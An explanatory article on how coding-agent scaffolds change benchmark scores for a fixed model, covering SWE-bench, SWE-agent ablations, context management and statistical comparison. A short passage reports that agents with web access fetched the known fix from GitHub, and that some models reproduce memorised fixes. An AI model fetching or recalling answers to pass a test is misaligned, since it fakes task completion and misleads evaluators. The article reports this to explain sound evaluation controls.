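# How much an agent's scaffold changes the score of a fixed model

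## What a scaffold is and how its effect on a score is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and responding to what they return. The model itself only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or retain anything from one call to the next. A second piece of software, the scaffold, writes the prompts, offers the tools, carries out the model's requests, manages the record of earlier steps and ends the run. Many authors call this software a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a model paired with a harness and divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager of the context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer that checks and constrains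 what the agent does.

One model can run in many scaffolds. Some developers make native scaffolds for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Other scaffolds are independent, such as the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small research scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. A score on an agent test therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when a table lists only the model. The score also depends on elicitation, which is what evaluators call their efforts to bring out a model's abilities through the scaffold, prompts, tools and budget.

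### One bug fix, step by step

Django, a Python web framework, has a login function that used to query the database even when the caller supplied no username. A user reported the unnecessary query, and the maintainers made the function return early if the username or password is missing. The bug is now a test task for agents, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints it with its fix. An agent would work on it roughly as follows.

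The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's report, the location of the code and a description of the tools. Small choices of wording can matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes its prompt in *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt states the model's budget in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and forbids changes to the tests, because a model that renames a method while tidying up may produce a sound fix that fails the grading. Some scaffolds also include a plan. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the prompt tells the agent to explore the repository, reproduce the error, edit the source, rerun the checks and consider edge cases. Other scaffolds leave the order of work to the model.

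The scaffold sends this text to the model, and the model replies with a request, here probably a search for the login function. The tool interface determines which requests the model can make. mini-SWE-agent offers only the bash command line, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, as Liu and Han (2026) describe in *What Does a Harness Buy?* The scaffold then runs the command, and scaffolds differ in how they do this. mini-SWE-agent starts every command afresh, so changing directory in one step doesn't affect the next. Its developers credit this choice with much of the agent's stability.

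The scaffold sends the output back to the model in another call, together with everything that came before it, and the cycle repeats. The total amount of text the model reads therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and 820,000 over 40. The conversation also grows towards the limit of the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at one call. The way a scaffold handles that limit is called context management. mini-SWE-agent does nothing, and the run ends when the history no longer fits. Claude Code and OpenCode use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version so the run can continue. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a mechanical rule that leaves the four newest tool results whole and cuts the middle out of older ones once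 the prompt fills half the window. In one run on another Django bug, the rule reduced a result of 26,684 characters to 512.

The model may write a malformed request or start a command that never finishes. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), mini-SWE-agent adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop. Lewis's scaffold also detects when the model repeats a command and gets the same failure, and sends a message telling it to try something else. Some scaffolds have the model attempt the whole bug fix several times, then choose one attempt with a verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges attempts.

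The model usually ends the run. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent describes a purely mechanical program that runs the tools the model requests and calls the model again until the model gives a final answer instead of a request. The scaffold also limits steps, tokens, time or money. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million re-read from a cache, and makes the model submit its work as it stands once it passes either limit.

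The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. A separate program outside the scaffold grades the patch by applying it and running two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before still works. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. The resolve rate, or pass@1, is the share of tasks solved when the agent submits one attempt per task. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which.

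### The SWE-bench family

The Django task comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that researchers have used for many scaffold comparisons. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 open-source Python projects. It kept the 2,294 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that turned at least one failing test into a passing one. The best model in the paper's first experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of these tasks. It had no agent loop. A search program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch from them.

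SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench's maintainers chose self-contained tasks, excluding, for example, any whose fix changes more than one file. Researchers were still using Lite in 2026.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers reviewing each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Scores on Verified became a standard part of new model announcements. Most of its tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of them in under an hour.

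In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model it probed could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. When given part of the report on the Django login function, GPT-5.2 wrote out the maintainers' fix exactly. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

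OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 longer tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Its reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. By then, the best scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

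These faults distort estimates of a model's absolute ability more than comparisons of two scaffolds around one model. A test that rejects correct patches rejects them from both scaffolds, and the model can use a memorised fix with either. But such tasks give the same result with almost any scaffold, so fewer tasks can show a difference. A small gap between scaffolds on Verified may partly reflect this.

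### What a comparison has to hold equal

A fixed-model comparison compares two scores obtained with the same model weights and tasks but different scaffolds. Keeping the tasks the same takes care, because evaluators often drop tasks that fail to run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and reports that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

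Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write for themselves before they act. Scaffolds can have different defaults for this setting, so Liu and Han set it to high in all three of their scaffolds wherever the model allowed it. Budgets also need to be checked. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*, one agent had a cap of $10 per task and the agent it was compared with, Codex, had none, but this didn't affect the comparison because no task reached $10 with either agent.

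Network access can invalidate a comparison because the real fixes are public. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut the connection. Epoch AI also blocks network access, and it deletes the part of each project's version history that postdates the issue report, because that contains the fix too.

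Both sides of the comparison must also be graded the same way and, as far as possible, run on the same hardware. The Center for AI Safety documents its hardware for this reason in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and it checked its set-up by first reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Conditions can rarely be made identical. For example, Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a translation layer, and Liu and Han could only list such differences and check the effect of each.

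When several things change at once, nobody can tell which of them changed the score. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in one release. Scores rose significantly, and an unknown part of the rise came from the scaffold.

Token limits also matter because a scaffold can raise a score by using more tokens. Brand and Denain point out that some scaffolds generate several solutions and select the best, which raises both the score and the cost. The gain is real, but the user pays for it on every task, and a simpler scaffold might have achieved the same gain for the same money. A scaffold that solves more tasks with the same number of tokens makes better use of the model. Suppose scaffold A costs $1 per task, and scaffold B costs $4 and scores higher. It is more informative to compare B with a version of A that also spends $4, on extra attempts or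 longer runs. Brand and Denain suggest looking at the score from a single attempt, since that is closer to what users of coding tools experience. This removes repeated attempts from the comparison, though one attempt can still run four times as long as another.

### Telling a difference from chance

Suppose now that everything is equal, and that on 100 tasks scaffold A solves 60 and scaffold B solves 66. The gap is six points (percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages). Since both scaffolds faced the same tasks, an evaluator can pair the results task by task:

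| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 51 | 9 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 25 |

On 76 tasks the outcome is the same, and those tasks give no hint as to which scaffold is better. The evidence lies in the other 24, of which A alone solves 9 and B alone solves 15. The standard test for such data, McNemar's, uses only the items on which two conditions disagree, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains. If neither scaffold had an advantage, each of the 24 would be a fair coin toss, and the exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 15:

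$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.31$$

A split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would turn up about three times in ten between equally good scaffolds, so the six-point gap cannot be distinguished from chance. With 24 disagreements, B would need to win 18 to 6, a gap of twelve points, to bring *p* below the usual 0.05. But a six-point gap would be enough if B had solved every task that A solved and six more, because the split would then be 6 to 0 and *p* about 0.03. The headline scores are 60 and 66 in both cases, so a careful comparison also reports the disagreements.

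A high *p* does not show that the scaffolds are equally good. In the example, a 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 3.5 points in A's favour to about 15.5 in B's. Pairing the results by task has already narrowed this interval by reducing the standard error from 6.8 points to 4.9. Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from the models, whose output is partly random. A rerun of the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks solves a somewhat different set.

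In a real case with a much clearer split, Lewis compared configurations of a scaffold using the same model, tasks, 20,480-token window and 480-second limit. A plain configuration solved 43 of 169 Verified tasks, while one that shortened old results and interrupted repetition solved 72 (McNemar's test, *p* < 0.0001). But that test assumes the tasks are independent, and tasks from the same software project resemble one another. When Lewis compared whole projects instead and corrected for running six such tests, the difference in solved tasks on Verified was no longer significant.

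Correcting for multiple comparisons matters when a table ranks many agents, because some pairs will look different by chance. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compares 11 configurations on 110 tasks, which makes 55 pairs. In one pair, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude Fable 5 did not. The *p*-value for this pair is 0.024 on its own but 0.48 after correction for all 55 comparisons, so the pair counts as a tie.

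These measurements show a scaffold's effect on one model, but the effect may differ on another. Model-scaffold interaction is the extent of that difference. When the interaction is strong, a gain found with one model may shrink or reverse with another, and part of the credit for a score belongs to the combination rather than to the model or the scaffold alone.

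## SWE-agent: a tool interface built for a language model

Early language-model agents mostly used software made for people, such as the Linux command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that a model is a different kind of user and needs its own interface. A person can skip irrelevant text on a screen, but every line that reaches a model takes up room in its context window and may distract it. A person's code editor also marks a missing bracket immediately, whereas a model that edits a file from the command line gets no warning that it has broken the file. The Princeton group, which had also made SWE-bench, called the layer between model and computer the agent-computer interface, and changed only that layer while leaving the model's weights alone. Guo and colleagues credit this work with the first experimental evidence that interface design matters.

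### The parts of the interface

SWE-agent lets the model run ordinary shell commands and adds a small set of its own. Three of these are search commands, one for finding files by name, one for searching within a file, and one for searching within a directory. A shell search for a common word can give the model too many irrelevant matches. If a SWE-agent search has more than 50 matches, it returns none of them and suggests a narrower query.

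The file viewer shows up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, the file's path, and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line. To edit, it gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace, along with the new text, and the viewer then shows the changed passage. With only a shell, the model has to rewrite the whole file or use a utility such as sed, and neither method shows it the result. Sed also handles edits badly when they are longer than one-line substitutions.

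A syntax checker examines each edit. If the edit introduces a serious error, SWE-agent discards it, shows the model the error and the code around it, and asks for another attempt. This is meant to prevent a common failure in which a model breaks the code's indentation and then edits the same lines over and over. Even with the checker, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

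SWE-agent also trims the history. It keeps the last five outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line, so the model has a record of what it did without rereading outdated versions of files. The prompt includes a demonstration of how to use the commands. SWE-agent's developers arrived at this design by reading runs on separate development tasks and trying different settings for the viewer and the history.

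### The gain in 2024

The main experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The table shows its results on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Like the first SWE-bench experiments, the retrieval-only set-up has no agent loop.

| Set-up with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved | Resolve rate | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 8 | 2.67% | $0.13 |
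| Plain shell, no demonstration | 22 | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell with demonstration | 33 | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 286 (12.47%) and retrieval alone solved about 30 (1.31%). The group did not run the plain shell on the full set.

The paper's headline gain over the shell, 10.7 points or 32 tasks, compares SWE-agent, which had a demonstration, with a shell agent that had none. Against the shell agent with a demonstration, the gain is 7 points, or 21 tasks. SWE-agent still solves 64% more tasks, at a slightly higher cost per solved task. This gain is also unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test would give a *p* of about 0.03 even in the least favourable case, where the two agents solved none of the same tasks.

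Claude 3 Opus solved 39 SWE-bench Lite tasks with SWE-agent and 13 with retrieval. The experiment didn't include a shell-only run for Claude, so it can't separate the effect of SWE-agent's interface from the effect of using any interactive agent.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time, again with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved | Difference in tasks | Difference in points |
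|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | | |
| No edit command | 31 | −23 | −7.7 |
| Edit command without syntax check | 45 | −9 | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 36 | −18 | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 47 | −7 | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 43 | −11 | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 38 | −16 | −5.3 |
| Full history | 45 | −9 | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 49 | −5 | −1.7 |

The editor contributed most to SWE-agent's score. Removing it cut the number of solved tasks from 54 to 31. The plain shell with a demonstration solved 33, so the search commands and the viewer brought no visible benefit on their own. The editor's syntax check accounts for 9 of the 23 tasks lost.

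One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, as editors such as Vim do. People find this convenient, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, which used up its budget or its context window. It solved 11 fewer tasks with this tool than with no search commands.

SWE-agent solved 11 fewer tasks than with its default settings when the file viewer showed only 30 lines, and 16 fewer when it showed the whole file. It solved 9 fewer when it kept the full history.

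The smaller differences are less certain. Removing the demonstration lowered the score by five tasks, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if the two versions differed on no other tasks (*p* = 0.06). Losses of 7 to 11 tasks would be significant only if the two versions otherwise solved nearly the same tasks. That is doubtful, because the set of solved tasks changed considerably across six runs of an unchanged SWE-agent, even though the overall score stayed fairly steady. The editor's effect is significant regardless of how much the solved tasks overlapped.

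### From special tools back to the shell

Other developers adopted and refined the idea of a purpose-built editor. Anthropic tried several ways for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to specify an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives the old text and the new text instead of line numbers, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file.

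The SWE-agent team has since built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the viewer, search commands, editor and syntax check and keeps the complete history. It resembles the plain-shell agent that SWE-agent beat in 2024. On the project page, the team reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified and says that more capable models no longer need much of the earlier tooling. Liu and Han later measured 93.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, on 391 tasks that excluded Verified's hardest group.

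These scores show that a shell is enough for a strong model to do well, but finding out whether SWE-agent's tools would still help requires running the same model in both scaffolds. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists several such pairs from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2% in SWE-agent and 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of about two tasks in 500. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored half a point higher in mini-SWE-agent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% in SWE-agent and 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 38 tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 2.4 to 4.4 points higher in SWE-agent.

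The listing is second-hand, but independent runs give some support to its lower figures. Vals AI, an evaluation company, measured 70.0% in mini-SWE-agent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with its thinking mode on) and Kimi K2.5. In the listing, SWE-agent's advantage averages 3 points across the six models compared above, so the gain has shrunk from the earlier 7 points, though it remains for some models. The drop is much larger in relative terms, because the 7 points were on a base of 11% and the 3 points are on a base of about 70%.

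### Changing one component at a time in 2026

Because two whole scaffolds differ in many ways at once, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one in which they could vary the context management, planning and tools separately. They tested three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion). They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of complete jobs on the command line. Each agent had up to 300 steps per task.

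The experiments covered five methods of context management at four window sizes for every model and benchmark. At the largest window, one additional run switched off planning and another removed the special tools. That makes 22 settings per model and benchmark, and 176 in all. Each setting was run once, so small differences deserve little weight, particularly on Terminal-Bench, where one task is worth more than a point.

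One context-management method did nothing and let the run fail when the window was full. A second replaced old tool outputs with short stubs, and a third did the same but let the model recall the originals. A fourth had the model summarise older steps. The fifth combined stubs, recall and summaries in stages, inserting stubs when the window was 60% full and adding summaries at 85%.

With a window of 32,000 tokens, the four active methods of managing context scored on average 35.7 points higher on Verified than no management. The advantage fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. In the smallest window, the largest Nemotron solved 32 Verified tasks without management and between 257 and 292 with it. Most of the benefit came from preventing overflow, which cut runs short. Without management, 78.7% of Verified runs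 overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed.

The active methods achieved similar scores, and the staged one was cheapest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The recall tool made almost no difference. Models rarely used it, and stubs with recall beat plain stubs in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three.

SWE-agent's trimmed history is an early version of the stub method. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3 points, close to the 2.7 points that Fan and colleagues found for a window of the same size. Both figures are noisy, so the match may be a coincidence. Trimming history should still remain useful as models improve, because even a very skilled model can't continue once its context window is full.

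In the planning condition, the model writes a plan with a special tool and updates it during the task, and the scaffold shows it the current plan before every step. This raised the number of Verified tasks the smallest Nemotron solved from 68 to 126. Without a plan, half of its runs lasted five turns or fewer, and 68.6% ended before it had edited anything, compared with 27.8% with a plan.

The other three models solved slightly fewer Verified tasks with a plan (13, 10 and 2 fewer), but none of these differences was significant. For the two strongest, the largest Nemotron and Mistral, the plan cut costs on Verified by about 30% and 32%, mainly because they spent fewer steps rechecking edits they had already made. Planning made Verified runs more expensive for the middle Nemotron.

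**Tools.** The full set had separate tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages, along with bash. The bash-only version removed everything except bash and the tools for planning and recall. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Model | Verified, all tools | Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
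| Nemotron-3 30B | 126 | 51 | 12 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 220 | 212 | 25 | 21 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 329 | 347 | 40 | 45 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 343 | 227 | 33 | 39 |

The smallest Nemotron did significantly worse with bash alone on both benchmarks, and the largest did significantly better on Verified. Its cost per Verified task also fell from $2.33 to $1.11. With bash, the model made larger edits (the median size of the largest edit in a run rose from 18 lines to 54) and corrected them less often.

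Fan and colleagues conclude that models with good command of the shell can do without special tools. General ability alone is not enough, since Mistral, the best of the four models on Verified with all tools, solved 116 fewer tasks (23.2 points) with only bash. Almost a third of its bash-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with all tools. The special tools also included an automatic check of Python code after each edit, much like SWE-agent's, and losing it may explain part of the difference.

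### Restricting the tools of commercial agents

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports a similar test inside two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent was tested with three sets of tools: its default set, a set that kept bash and the tools for reading and searching but removed those for editing, and a single tool that runs Python and bash code in a session that stays open between calls. The tasks were 100 from SWE-bench and 93 computation problems that the researchers wrote. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set.

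For each agent and type of task, the resolve rates with the three tool sets were within 3 points of each other. On SWE-bench, Claude Code scored 1.67 points lower with the single tool than with its default set, and Codex scored 0.33 points higher, but neither difference was significant. Removing only the editing tools resembles SWE-agent's ablation without the edit command, which lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points in 2024. In 2026, removing the editing tools lowered the newer models' scores by less than 3 points.

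The single tool changed costs more than scores. Codex was 19.9% cheaper with it on SWE-bench because it combined several look-ups in one script and shortened very long outputs. Claude wrote 39.9% more output on the same tasks because it had to express every edit as a script. Its costs rose by 14.4%, though the increase was not significant. On the computation problems, the single tool made Claude 24.6% cheaper.

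The Codex result has a weakness because Codex has no switch for turning off its patching tool, so the researchers could only instruct the model not to use it. The model appears to have complied, since they counted at most 7 uses in the logs for a restricted condition, compared with 344 in the default one.

### General ability or practice with the shell

Some models need the special tools much less than GPT-4 Turbo did. The SWE-agent team's explanation is that models became more capable. A better model makes fewer syntax errors, searches more precisely and can write a reliable multi-line edit in bash, so it needs less help from the interface. Alternatively, the models may do well with a shell because developers have since trained them on agents that work through one.

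If a model does well with one interface because of general ability, it should also do well with another reasonable interface, but if it does well because of practice, it may do badly with an interface that differs from the one it trained on.

Mistral's results fit the practice explanation better. Its loss on Verified can't be because it is generally unable to use a shell, since it solved six more Terminal-Bench tasks with bash alone. With all the tools available, it used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on Verified. It seems to have learned to repair repositories with file tools and do command-line jobs in the shell. The smallest Nemotron had a cruder habit of calling file tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls.

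Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, provide more direct evidence. They found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. Developers can also easily train models on the shell. The SWE-agent team recommends mini-SWE-agent for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to avoid fitting a model too closely to one scaffold. The team lists NVIDIA among the tool's users, but that doesn't establish that NVIDIA trained Nemotron with it.

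General ability probably explains part of the change too. Yang, Yu and Desell served the single code tool from their own software, so Claude and GPT-5.5 are unlikely to have trained with that exact tool, yet neither scored much lower with it. But both could surely already write Python and bash, so the tool was not very unfamiliar. As model size increases within the Nemotron family, the effect of removing the special tools also goes from a loss of 75 Verified tasks to a loss of 8 and then a gain of 18. Fan and colleagues caution that the models may also differ in training and in their earlier exposure to tools.

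The explanations overlap, since practice can make a model more capable. But training seems to explain the large losses better, because Mistral had one despite being strong overall. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one using a shell and the other using file tools, then run both copies in both interfaces and in a third that neither had seen.

The scaffold's effect on scores matters when reading model rankings. SWE-bench runs every model on its bash-only leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent so that readers can compare models rather than scaffolds. However, SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from mini-SWE-agent's first two major versions may not be comparable, because the first reads commands out of the model's text and the second uses formal tool calls. A common scaffold also doesn't suit all models equally. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Mistral solved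 123 more Verified tasks than the middle Nemotron when both had all the tools, but only 15 more when both had bash alone.

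## One model under many scaffolds on SWE-bench

SWE-bench's public leaderboards contain many unplanned scaffold comparisons, because many teams have submitted scores for the same few models in their own scaffolds. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counts 17 entries on SWE-bench Lite that use only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical one scores 41%, and the best scores 48.3%. The 14 entries with GPT-4o have a typical score of 28.8% and a best score of 39.3%. These comparisons are loose, since submitters choose their own budgets and settings, and entries that name the same model may use different versions of it.

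### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

Guo and colleagues list six scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, from 33.6% to 53.6%, and attribute the 20-point range to the scaffold. Anthropic's scaffold gives the model a prompt, a shell and an edit tool, and lets it decide how to proceed. OpenHands, an open-source environment, adds web browsing and interactive Python. AutoCodeRover and PatchPilot lead the model through stages such as searching the code, reproducing the bug and checking the repair, while Agentless has no agent loop.

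| Scaffold | Model version | Tasks solved | Resolve rate | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | June 2024 | 168 | 33.6% | Its developers |
| Anthropic's shell and edit tools | October 2024 | 245 | 49.0% | Anthropic |
| Agentless | October 2024 | 254 | 50.8% | Its developers |
| AutoCodeRover | October 2024 | 259 | 51.8% | Its developers |
| OpenHands with CodeAct 2.1 | October 2024 | 265 | 53.0% | Its developers |
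| PatchPilot | October 2024 | 268 | 53.6% | Its developers |

Most of the spread arises because the SWE-agent row used an older version of the model. Anthropic released an upgrade under the same name in October 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the company's scores as 33.4% for the old version and 49% for the new one. Anthropic says it used one scaffold for all the models it compared, so the upgrade alone apparently raised the score by 15.6 points. The old version scored almost the same in Anthropic's scaffold as in SWE-agent. Without the SWE-agent row, the spread is 4.6 points, or 23 tasks.

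Even a small gap in score could change a leaderboard position. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) notes that OpenHands ranked third at the end of December 2024 and Anthropic's own entry ninth, although both used the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference was 20 tasks, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two agents' results differed on fewer than about 95 tasks.

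Changing the model had a much larger effect in this period. *PatchPilot* (2025) reports results for three models in the PatchPilot scaffold on 100 SWE-bench Lite tasks that at least one leading system had already solved. GPT-4o solved 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39 and o3-mini 43.

### Agentless and the fixed pipeline

In an agent loop, the model decides after every step what to do next. Agentless (Xia et al., 2024) instead follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and validating it. For the Django login bug, the software would prompt the model for the fault's probable location, then for a patch to that code, and then test the patch. The model can't search the repository aimlessly or stop before it has written anything. But it also can't respond to unexpected findings, so if the first stage picks the wrong file, the repair stage works on the wrong file too.

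This approach beat free-running agents when models were poor at directing their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tested GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds, and Agentless did best at 33.2%. Brand and Denain compare that with 23% in SWE-agent, a gap of about 10 points. Guo and colleagues report 38.8% for GPT-4o in Agentless, 5.6 points above OpenAI's figure, which would make the gap with SWE-agent 15.6 points. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default settings or the closest documented ones, and warned that its results might therefore differ from the leaderboard's.

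The gap was wider still for DeepSeek R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025. It scored 33% in Epoch AI's set-up, which used SWE-agent's tools, whereas DeepSeek reported 57.6% in Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools they were given, which made the run fail. Agentless doesn't require a model to direct its own work with tools, so the lower score may partly reflect difficulty using the interface rather than difficulty with the code. The scores also came from different organisations, so other differences may have contributed.

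With the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 1.8 points higher than Anthropic's simple loop and 2.2 points lower than OpenHands. Anthropic noticed in its logs that this version corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions where the older models had repeated a mistake, which is behaviour a free-running loop needs. Guo and colleagues think fixed pipelines can still do better when the objective is narrow and a program can check the result, as is the case for most tasks on Verified.

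### Models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified

The next table gives scores for later models. Most come from Guo and colleagues, and the DeepSeek pair comes from Brand and Denain. The Grok 4 scores come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which cites them from other reports. The GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

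| Model and release date | Scaffolds and resolve rates | Spread in points | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | mini-SWE-agent 52.8%; SWE-agent with tools 63.2%; Anthropic's 63.7%; a custom scaffold 70.2% | 17.4 | SWE-bench team, submitters, Anthropic |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | SWE-agent's tools 33%; Agentless 57.6% | 24.6 | Epoch AI, DeepSeek |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | mini-SWE-agent 64.9%; OpenHands 70.4%; SWE-agent with tools 72.4%; Anthropic's 72.7% | 7.8 | SWE-bench team, submitters, Anthropic |
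| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | mini-SWE-agent 67.6%; SWE-agent with tools 73.2% | 5.6 | SWE-bench team, submitters |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | SWE-agent 58.6%; xAI's 72–75% | 13 to 16 | Vals AI, xAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three scaffolds | up to 11 | Reported by Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Three scaffolds | up to 15 | Reported by Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | mini-SWE-agent 76.8%; OpenHands 77.6%; Anthropic's 80.9% | 4.1 | SWE-bench team, submitters, Anthropic |
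| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | mini-SWE-agent 74.2%; Google's 76.2% | 2.0 | SWE-bench team, Google |

Epoch AI's two figures are differences between the best and worst of three scaffolds. Chance can't plausibly explain them, because with scores near 65% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3 points, even before pairing the results by task.

These ranges are also large enough to change which model looks better. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart as running from about 55% to 72% across both models. Since Kimi K2 Thinking's scores span 15 points and GPT-5's span 11, Kimi must have reached about 70% or more in its best scaffold, and GPT-5 must have scored about 61% or less in its worst. GPT-5 at its best must also have beaten Kimi at its worst by a similar margin.

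Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold affects the overall score more than any other test setup choice, particularly for weaker models. It recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best models can do. Tuning a scaffold to each model would risk overfitting the scaffold to the test. A standard scaffold still isn't neutral, and organisations have settled on different ones. SWE-bench now shows mini-SWE-agent results by default on Verified, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro in a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2.

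Part of a scaffold's effect can come from the API it uses to call the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API, which returns the model's output differently from the older standard one. Two scaffolds that look alike to a user may use different APIs.

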